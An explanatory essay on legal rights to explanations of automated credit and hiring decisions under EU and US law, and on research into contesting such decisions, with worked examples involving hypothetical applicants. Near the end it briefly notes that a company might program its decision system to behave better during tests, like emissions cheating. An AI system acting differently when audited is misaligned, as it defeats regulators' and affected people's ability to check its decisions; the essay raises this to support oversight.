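Two provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

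The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how scholars disagreed about whether the regulation created a full right to an explanation or only a very limited right to be informed.

The word "solely" also seemed to leave a gap, because credit bureaus calculate scores but banks decide on loans. A German bank refused a customer a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit bureau. When the customer asked how the scoring worked, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, kept the weights secret, and pointed out that its business partners made the decisions.

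That argument failed before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on the meaning of EU law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not owe the customer an explanation, and the lender generally could not give one because it does not know how the bureau calculates its scores.

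The ruling still does not cover people whose cases a human actually decides. If Dana's loan officer treats her score of 0.30 as one factor among several and sometimes lends to people with lower scores, Article 22 probably does not apply. Better human oversight therefore weakens her claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

### The refused phone contract

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman the court calls CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked Vienna's city council to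 enforce the ruling. The council refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the ruling.

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Because of this contradiction, the Vienna court that heard her next case saw clear signs that the company's information was contrary to the facts. If the company had sent CK a false account that fitted the refusal, the court would have had no such contradiction to notice.

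An expert appointed by that court listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people have a right to enough information to verify an explanation. It feared that without such a right, any company could provide false information.

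In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU first compared the wording of Article 15(1)(h) across languages. The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information and the Spanish to significant information, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word that means procedure and the Polish text one that means principles. The Court then held that the main purpose of the right under Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision, and that these rights fall short of their purpose if people cannot understand the reasons first.

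This is close to Buijsman's argument that Dana cannot rebut reasoning she has not seen. The Court adopted this view as its interpretation of what the legislators intended, so it did not need to ask whether people who receive explanations contest decisions more successfully.

The judges derived from this "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the processing does not exempt the company, so a lender that cannot explain its own neural network must still provide an explanation. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarised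 the standard as an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The Court added that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, which is better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision. Dana would not learn from such an explanation whether the model also used her postcode, though the Court's standard entitles her to know which data the bank used. A bank that relied on counterfactuals would probably also have to describe at least the other data and their role.

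The judges gave people less ability to verify an explanation than the Vienna court had hoped. They pointed out that people can check their *personal data* under another part of Article 15, and required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the score it had sent CK and the assessment behind the refusal. But they did not adopt the expert's list or grant a general right to enough information to test an explanation. Dana's bank would therefore have to tell her the truth about its model, but she would usually be unable to check that it had.

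### Trade secrets and the German judgments

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would disclose a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore check an explanation against material the person never sees, if the person brings a case and it has the expertise.

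German courts soon applied the ruling to SCHUFA. LG Bayreuth, a regional court, held in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) that a credit bureau has to explain which data affect a score, how, and with what weight. General information about the calculation was not enough, and trade secrecy was no defence. The court also accepted that people can claim damages for non-material harm when opaque processing leaves them feeling powerless.

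The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four similar cases on 21 October 2026. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the claimants argued that SCHUFA's scoring was not transparent and that the information it gave them was inadequate. Each had received a letter in 2023 with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months, including a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, use of credit and length of credit history.

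SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the judges rejected much of its legal argument. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), they held that if a score really determined whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret.

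The claimants lost because the higher regional court in Dresden, which had ruled partly in their favour, had not properly established that each score had this decisive effect. The Dresden court must now examine the scores one by one, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. SCHUFA therefore does not have to disclose anything more for now (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*).

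The dispute over proof matters as much as the one over secrecy. A person who wants an explanation has to show that a lender relied heavily on the score, but the lender's procedures are usually internal. The Federal Court of Justice named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. It also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", the score people are most likely to know about, because SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves.

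If Dana lived in Germany and could show that a SCHUFA score had decided her case, she should learn, for instance, that her use of credit hurt her score more than her payment history helped it. She could check the underlying entries for mistakes, but she would not necessarily learn how SCHUFA treats different entries of the same type.

### New rights for borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions leave out. Article 18(8) applies to every credit assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for human intervention, state their view and have the lender review the assessment. They can also demand a clear and comprehensible explanation, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing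 and its significance and effects on the decision.

Courts have not yet had time to interpret these terms. Górski lists what a lender might offer as "the logic": a bare statement that it used an AI system, a description of where the system fits into its procedures, the input data, the general influence of each input, the influence of each input in the particular case, or the complete formula. Since the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, courts will probably draw on the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, which would rule out the bare statement and the complete formula.

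The directive also limits what lenders may consider. An assessment has to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the model had penalised Dana for her postcode, she might argue that the bank had broken this rule, but she would first have to find out about the postcode, which an explanation that mentioned only her income would hide.

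### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Unlike the GDPR, it gives overseers a large role. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) identifies three layers of duties. Developers must document how the system works and give instructions to the organisations that use it. Those organisations must then explain certain decisions to the people affected.

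Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
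- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These abilities correspond closely to the knowledge and power in Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight. The Act requires effective oversight and leaves open whether explanations are the way to achieve it. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but it does not require overseers to have an explanation for every output. A loan officer who could recognise unreliable scores from confidence estimates and records of past errors might well satisfy the article.

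Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that an organisation makes about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations have to cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human makes the final choice, as in most hiring. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and Górski concludes that for credit scoring the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead.

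An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems like Dana's to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which deals mainly with monitoring and market surveillance and applied from 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. It is unclear how much a rejected job applicant can demand under Article 86 before the other duties start, because the right depends on the system being high-risk.

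The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned against expecting too much of explanations. Its guidance paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which explicitly offers no legal interpretation, lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a flawed assumption. Explanation methods usually clarify routine decisions, but an overseer matters most when something unusual happens that the system can't handle well. A coherent account of a bad decision can also give people false confidence in it.

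The same paper nevertheless recommends that systems be explainable. For tasks such as credit scoring, where overseers have no natural baseline for judging a result, it favours models that people can understand directly. It presents SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as practical but limited substitutes when a model is opaque. These positions are compatible, since an explanation can help with ordinary cases and fail in unusual ones. But a bank can learn little from them about how much safety it gains by showing the officer an explanation.

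The EDPS paper also adopts the four conditions of effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues, and treats explanation as only one way to meet one of them. It recommends that organisations give overseers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and protect them from reprisals when they override it. In Polish employment offices, local managers sometimes discouraged staff from overriding an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, or even prohibited it, in which case a better explanation would not have helped.

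### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before the current interest in AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards.

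The official commentary on Regulation B is unusually clear that the reasons a lender gives must reflect its model. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the true reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

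The requirements for detail are much weaker. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. The commentary also lets lenders choose the principal reasons in more than one way, for example by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

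These two methods can give different answers. Suppose Dana's bank used a simple scorecard, with the following points for two of its factors.

| Factor | Dana's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| Debt | 12 | 24 | 20 |

Dana is 8 points short on income and 12 short on debt compared with people who barely passed, so debt is the main reason. She is 15 short on income and 8 short on debt compared with all applicants, which makes income the main reason. Both answers are lawful and describe the scorecard correctly. An opaque model has no points to compare, so the lender has to use a method such as SHAP to estimate what each input contributed.

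In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders could not use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders relying on them must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for some models. In a 2023 circular, it said that lenders could not pick the nearest item from the regulation's sample form if it was not the true reason. For example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut someone's credit because of particular purchases.

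The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and the regulation still apply, so lenders must still give specific reasons. But they no longer have official guidance that post-hoc explanations need validation, and a court would have to infer that requirement from the regulation's wording.

Outside credit, people's rights to an explanation depend largely on which state they live in. In 2024, Colorado passed an act that required a statement of the principal reasons when AI contributed substantially to an adverse decision, such as one about a job or a home. The legislature later postponed the act's start date, and a newer Colorado measure, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027.

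### Whether the law requires faithful explanations

Some of these rules come close to requiring faithfulness. They differ in how firmly they tie the explanation to what the model did.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can demand | Connection to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles behind the result | Must be those "actually applied" |
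| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The logic of the assessment and its effects on the decision | Not spelled out |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on a high-risk system's output, if no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Concerns the decision more than the model |
| Regulation B (United States) | Refusals of credit, whoever or whatever decides | Specific principal reasons | Must relate to factors actually scored |

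A false explanation would breach the GDPR and Regulation B, however convincing it was. The bank has broken both laws if its language model cites Dana's income when it really used her postcode. The AI Act's requirement is less clear, because an employer might explain the system's role by truthfully describing how its recruiters used a ranking, without knowing why the system ranked anyone as it did.

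None of the rules specifies how accurate an approximation has to be. A bank might explain its model with a simpler one that gives the same result for 95% of applicants. No statute specifies whether that is close enough, or what Dana can do if she is among the other 5%.

It is also unclear what the explanation has to be faithful to. Górski gives the example of a model that generally gives income half the weight but refuses a particular person because of their credit history. Stating the average weights would describe the model accurately but mislead the person about why they were refused. An appeal court in Amsterdam nevertheless held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the aggregate weights, and an Austrian federal court took a similar view. The CJEU's judgment in CK's case seems to require more, since it covers how the company used the particular person's data to reach the result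 in their case.

Sovrano and colleagues try to turn the AI Act's duties into technical requirements. For each duty, a legal expert on their team judged whether requirements for an explanation's faithfulness, stability and complexity were each mandatory, desirable or neither. The team then rated common explanation methods from 1 to 5. They gave exact SHAP values a 5 and LIME a 2 both for including only inputs that influenced the output and for including all such inputs. They gave SHAP a 3 and LIME a 2 for covering the model's complete rationale.

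These ratings are expert opinions. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised every one after reading the literature. They warn that the results do not prove legal compliance. Still, if they are right about LIME, a bank that relied on it alone would have trouble showing that it had described the procedure actually applied.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski argues that technical explanations give consumers only a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules without helping the people the rules are meant to protect. His argument has three steps.

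1. Engineers created explanation methods to help developers understand and repair models.
2. A consumer needs something different, namely knowledge that they can use to protect their interests.
3. A list of weights, or a notice that the bank used AI, does not give them this knowledge.

His evidence for the last step is indirect. He cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers looked at passages where a method had highlighted the most influential words. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighting, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. But these were professionals looking at documents, and a borrower who reads that her debts were too high may find that explanation much easier to understand.

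Górski wants companies to provide a justification instead. Like Babic and colleagues, he distinguishes how someone reached a conclusion from the reasons that support it, and compares companies to judges. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a refusal just by citing a credit score. It should tell Dana which facts and legal and contractual provisions it relied on, and how these led to the refusal.

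The CJEU already agrees with part of this. Since its 2025 judgment, a company that sends a consumer a page of formulas does not comply even formally, so Górski's criticism fits companies' practice better than it fits current law. Companies can also combine the two approaches. Under EU guidelines on the GDPR, which Górski quotes with approval, companies should state which categories of data they used, why these are relevant and how they affected the decision about the person. The first and last are facts about the system, and the second is a justification.

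Górski's proposal has the same weakness as Babic and colleagues' similar one if it is meant to replace technical explanation. A justification can be reasonable and still be untrue of the case. Górski suggests that language models might write justifications from a customer's file and the output of technical explanation methods. He recognises that such models make things up, and proposes logical rules to guide them. But if the technical explanation wrongly attributed Dana's refusal to her income, the language model would repeat the error in a well-argued letter. The letter would be easier to read than a list of weights and harder to doubt, but it would not describe the procedure the bank actually applied.

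## What an explanation can prove about a disputed decision

A correct explanation of how a bank's model refused a loan does not necessarily show that the refusal was a mistake. A person who wants the refusal reversed therefore needs both a correct explanation and evidence of a mistake. The GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but it does not specify what counts as such evidence.

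In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to work out mathematically what an explanation can prove about a disputed decision. Unlike someone who seeks recourse, a person who contests a loan refusal believes they would have repaid without any change in their circumstances, and wants the bank to correct its decision.

### Three decisions about one applicant

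Their framework compares three decisions about the same person, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse.

- **The decision that matches the true state** is $d^* = y$, where $y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not.
- **The decision that the correct features warrant** is $d(x) = 1$ if $p(x) > \tau$, and 0 otherwise. Here $x$ stands for the applicant's correct features, such as income and debt, $p(x)$ is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and $\tau$ is the risk threshold that the bank has chosen.
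- **The actual decision** is $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1$ if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, and 0 otherwise, where $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate of the probability and $\tilde{x}$ is the data on file.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it differs from the true state, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the correct features warrant. A warranted decision can still be wrong about the person. For example, a loan applicant whose whole file points to default might win the lottery and repay, which the bank could not have known at the time. But if the actual decision differs from the warranted one, somebody can look for the cause, which is either an inaccurate estimate by the model or an error in the file.

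### A mistake in the file

Suppose Marek applies for a loan from a bank that lends to anyone whose probability of repayment, as estimated by a model, is above 0.50. He earns $42,000, but a clerk swapped the digits and entered $24,000 in his file. The model's estimate is 0.30, so the bank refuses. The table shows what the model would have estimated for other versions of his file.

| Version of the file | Estimate | Decision |
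|---|---|---|
| As stored, with an income of $24,000 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Income of $36,000 | 0.51 | Approve |
| Income as stored, with $3,000 less debt | 0.51 | Approve |
| Correct income of $42,000 | 0.62 | Approve |

The bank can truthfully give Marek either of two counterfactual explanations. If it tells him it would have approved him at an income of $36,000, he knows something is wrong, because he earns more than that. If it tells him it would have approved him with $3,000 less debt, he learns nothing about the clerk's mistake and might spend months paying off debt to make up for it.

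Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is out of date or miscalculated. Since such errors are usually random, no rule for choosing counterfactuals can ensure that the one an applicant receives involves the faulty entry. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether these are correct. That would have exposed Marek's error every time, without any explanation of the model.

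Selbst and Barocas noticed something similar in 2018. Sandra Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to meet legal demands for transparency, but they gave only one example of a counterfactual that helps someone contest a decision. In that example, too, the fault was inaccurate or missing data rather than the model's reasoning.

### What a conflict with common sense shows

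Suppose the file is correct but the applicant suspects the model. Selbst and Barocas observed that people rely on intuitions to judge a model's rules. Freiesleben and colleagues formalise three of these intuitions and pair each with a common explanation method. They assume, in the applicant's favour, that each intuition is correct.

**Similar people should get the same decision.** A counterfactual can find a nearly identical applicant whom the model would treat differently. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case in a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. Their model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the bank should refuse both.

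They illustrate this with a small example. Suppose a single number $x$, between 0 and 1, describes each applicant and equals their true probability of repaying. If the bank's threshold is 0.50, it should refuse everyone below that and approve everyone above it. But its model estimates $2x$ for applicants below 0.50 and $2 - 2x$ for the rest, so the estimate rises and then falls as $x$ increases.

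| True probability of repaying | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 could find out that the bank would have approved them at 0.26 and correctly conclude that the model makes a mistake, but the mistake is that it approves the applicant at 0.26.

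**A higher value of a favorable input should not lower the estimate.** LIME can show whether an input raises or lowers the estimate for people similar to the applicant. For the applicant at 0.60, it would correctly show that a higher $x$ lowers the estimate, although a higher $x$ makes repayment more likely. The model's rule is wrong here, yet the bank rightly approves this applicant and everyone within 0.1 of them. A bank can also rightly refuse people for whom the model's rule is wrong in this way. A conflict of this type therefore proves even less than the previous one, because it only shows that some estimate nearby is wrong. It doesn't prove even that unless LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, which tests of faithfulness check.

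In real lending, the intuition may be wrong. Selbst and Barocas quote an American scoring system from around 1980 that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, only 27 after a year and a half, and 39 again only after seven and a half years. These scores may have reflected a real pattern in who repaid, even though someone who lost 12 points by staying put could reasonably call them absurd.

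An applicant might believe that some facts should settle a loan decision, for example that anyone with large savings deserves a loan. Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which a model almost always gives the same output, might reveal that the bank refuses nearly everyone whose account is overdrawn. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if enough people have both large savings and an overdrawn account, some nearby decision is wrong.

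This result seems weaker than it needs to be. If the savings rule is correct and the applicant has the savings, the refusal itself is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this conclusion only because the person in it falls outside the rule. But the applicant could use the rule to prove the mistake knowing only that the bank had said no. Rules this strong are also rare in lending, because someone with large savings can have even larger debts.

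### Grounds for a review

A bank can usually admit that its model errs somewhere near the applicant and still stand by its decision, because almost every model errs somewhere. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review. They ask only for the latter, which requires a serious possibility of error. If asking for 38 more would turn a refusal into an approval, a loan officer has good reason to look at the file. The proofs therefore undermine the use of explanations to overturn a decision, but an explanation can still justify a review.

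It is unclear how often explanations would provide even that much. Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the rejected applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual. Their model, a decision tree they had allowed to overfit, was right only 68% of the time. Since 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. A more careful lender's model would probably produce fewer such oddities.

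Freiesleben and colleagues cite Selbst and Barocas as the most detailed defenders of combining explanations with intuition. One example Selbst and Barocas discuss supports a more hopeful view. A model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was obviously wrong to anyone who knew about the two diseases, but the pattern was in the data because patients with asthma went to hospital sooner and received faster, more intensive care. Knowing this, doctors could tell that the model was wrong about patients with asthma but not about similar patients without it. The proofs do not cover people who know how a misleading pattern got into the data.

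But Selbst and Barocas are less hopeful than the later paper suggests. They point out that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, experts would not have known how to interpret it. Such cases matter because the value of machine learning lies largely in patterns that nobody would have guessed.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can be enough to make a bank reverse its decision.

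If the bank used the wrong income, Marek can show his payslips and ask it to run the model again with the correct figure. The estimate then rises to 0.62, which is above the threshold. This proves that the refusal was unwarranted only if the model is correct, and no model is correct about everyone. But the bank can't raise that objection without casting doubt on the model it used to refuse him. Marek therefore only has to show that the bank should apply the model to his real income. For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data on file about them and try out other inputs.

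**Disagreement between equally accurate models.** Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its starting point. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black and colleagues, who called it a "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would approve, the applicant can ask why the bank used the first.

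Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, and 40 would approve an applicant while 60 would refuse. If the correct features warrant approval, 60 of the models are wrong about this person. If they warrant refusal, 40 are wrong. So at least 40% are wrong in either case. In general, if a share $q$ of the models would approve,

$$P(\text{a randomly drawn model is wrong about this person}) \geq \min(q,\, 1-q)$$

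Freiesleben and colleagues consider this a principled basis for contesting a decision, but it has serious limits. The probability applies to a model drawn at random, whereas the applicant wants to know about the one that refused them. If refusal was warranted, that model is among the 60 that got it right. The bound also never exceeds 50%, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Agreement between models does not guarantee that they are correct, either. All 100 models might have refused Marek, because all would have used an income of $24,000. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that predictive multiplicity shows whether a prediction could have been different, regardless of whether it is correct.

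Disagreement between models is still a good reason for someone to review the case. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measures of how much models disagree about each person, which providers could report under the Act's accuracy rules. The amount of disagreement varies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studied predictions of reoffending, concludes that disagreement may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many distinct models make largely the same predictions. Researchers also know little about how much disagreement matters when people make the final decision. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), earlier research generally had not tested whether differences between models affect human decisions.

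The result also depends on which models the bank compares. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw them at random, without regard to the applicant's features. A small sample tends to understate disagreement. If 10% of all suitable models would approve an applicant, and the bank draws five suitable models at random, there is a 59% chance that all five refuse.

A person can dispute a decision by presenting relevant facts that the model did not use. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce early drafts and handwritten notes, which a professor would consider even though the detection software did not. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. Someone who offers it accepts that the decision was reasonable given the recorded features, but adds a new one.

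Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same record of missed payments. Only 300 of them would repay, so the bank refuses them all and is wrong about 300. Of the 1,000, 50 missed their payments during an illness from which they have recovered, and 40 of those 50 would repay. An applicant who can prove that they were ill therefore has a 0.80 probability of repaying, instead of 0.30. If the bank takes illness into account for everyone, it approves these 50 and is wrong about 10. It refuses the other 950 and is wrong about 260, so its total mistakes fall from 300 to 270.

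Freiesleben and colleagues present a general theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Their proof works for a threshold of 0.50, but not for every threshold. For example, suppose a bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 0.90. It has 100 similar applicants, of whom 91 would repay, so it lends to all of them and makes nine mistakes. New evidence divides them into 50 who will all repay and 50 of whom 41 will. The probability of repayment in the second group is 0.82, so the bank refuses all 50 and makes 41 mistakes by turning away people who would have repaid.

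The bank still prefers this outcome. A threshold of 0.90 implies that it considers one default as bad as turning away nine good borrowers, so its nine defaults had been as costly as turning away 81 good borrowers. It therefore has its own reasons to want more evidence, but 41 people who would have repaid lose their loans as a result.

A bank rarely has statistics on how illness affects repayment, so the applicant has to argue the point, and the two sides end up negotiating. Applicants also submit only the evidence that helps them, so a bank cannot treat this evidence like data it has collected from everyone.

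### Which errors counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote find that the value of a counterfactual depends on why the decision might be wrong. It is most useful for showing discrimination. Suppose a hiring model rejects Kenji but would have given him an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same. This is strong evidence of wrongdoing, whether or not Kenji would have been good at the job. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such complaints aside because their framework concerns the accuracy of decisions. A counterfactual can support Kenji's complaint directly because the complaint is about how the model treats race. Marek's complaint depends on whether he would repay, which no description of a model can establish.

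But Kenji needs the right counterfactual. A program that looks for the smallest change might report that he needed one more year of experience. That is useful for recourse, which requires changes people can make, but evidence of discrimination usually involves characteristics people can't change. Combinations of characteristics matter too. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. For ten characteristics with two values each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

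A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick one that suits its interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking and propose that companies give the explanation that best helps people understand why the model made its decision. Huang and Grote reply that Kenji should be able to contest the decision even if race was not the main reason for it.

They also consider a model that is accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. A hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he had eaten meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual that his diet affected the prediction, and so that he should bring his diagnosis as evidence to overrule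 it, but the counterfactual does not itself prove the prediction wrong. He can use it only because he knows how diet, iron and his illness are related, which many patients would not.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Since nobody can predict which counterfactual an applicant will need, Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose their own. They could submit altered versions of their file a limited number of times and see what the model does. Marek would need only one query. If he entered the details he believed were already in his file, including an income of $42,000, the model would approve him, and he would know that his file differed from what he had entered.

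Queries have to be limited because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from its answers. People then have to decide whether to begin with their strongest suspicion or test a wide range of possibilities. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model and earlier disputes could help. They admit that this would be expensive, and that knowing a model better also helps people manipulate it, which those who are already privileged are most likely to do.

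Selbst and Barocas warned in 2018 that interactive tools might "placate" people more than inform them. After a few experiments with a complicated model, people tend to settle on a simple rule that fits what they saw. This is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the whole model, but it matters less to Marek, who only wants to know what the model does with his correct income.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. People could request access within 30 days of a decision and make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made it. In one example, a hiring model gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This would not automatically reverse her rejection, but the employer would have to justify the difference. Stewart recognises that a company might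 program its system to behave better during tests, as carmakers have done with emissions tests, and recommends unannounced audits by regulators.

Stewart also reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of 109 cases where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in one of 11 where they had none. Among those with access, the success rate was 94% both for people who had received a detailed explanation and for people who had received none. These results support the view that evidence matters more than explanation, but only weakly. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and says that selection effects almost certainly explain much of the pattern, since lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about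 the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims, so the definition itself creates some of the association between access and success.

### Deciders who do not keep to their own rules

Freiesleben and colleagues rely on decision-makers' commitment to their own standards. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should welcome proof that it has misjudged someone. The applicant then does not need to win an argument about ethics or go to court. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that in many real disputes the two sides have different interests.

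A bank may want to lend to good borrowers and still have little reason to reconsider a refusal, because a review takes staff time and the profit on a small loan may not cover the cost. Huang and Grote go further and treat contesting a decision as adversarial from the start, because a company that admits an error may lose customers' trust or face legal claims. Some companies will therefore have an incentive to hide their mistakes.

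The standards themselves can also be the problem. If a bank sets its threshold at 0.99, it will refuse many people who would repay, yet those refusals are warranted under the framework. So are refusals based on postcode if postcode predicts default, even if it does so because of past discrimination. Those applicants have to challenge the bank's standards, because the bank applied them correctly.

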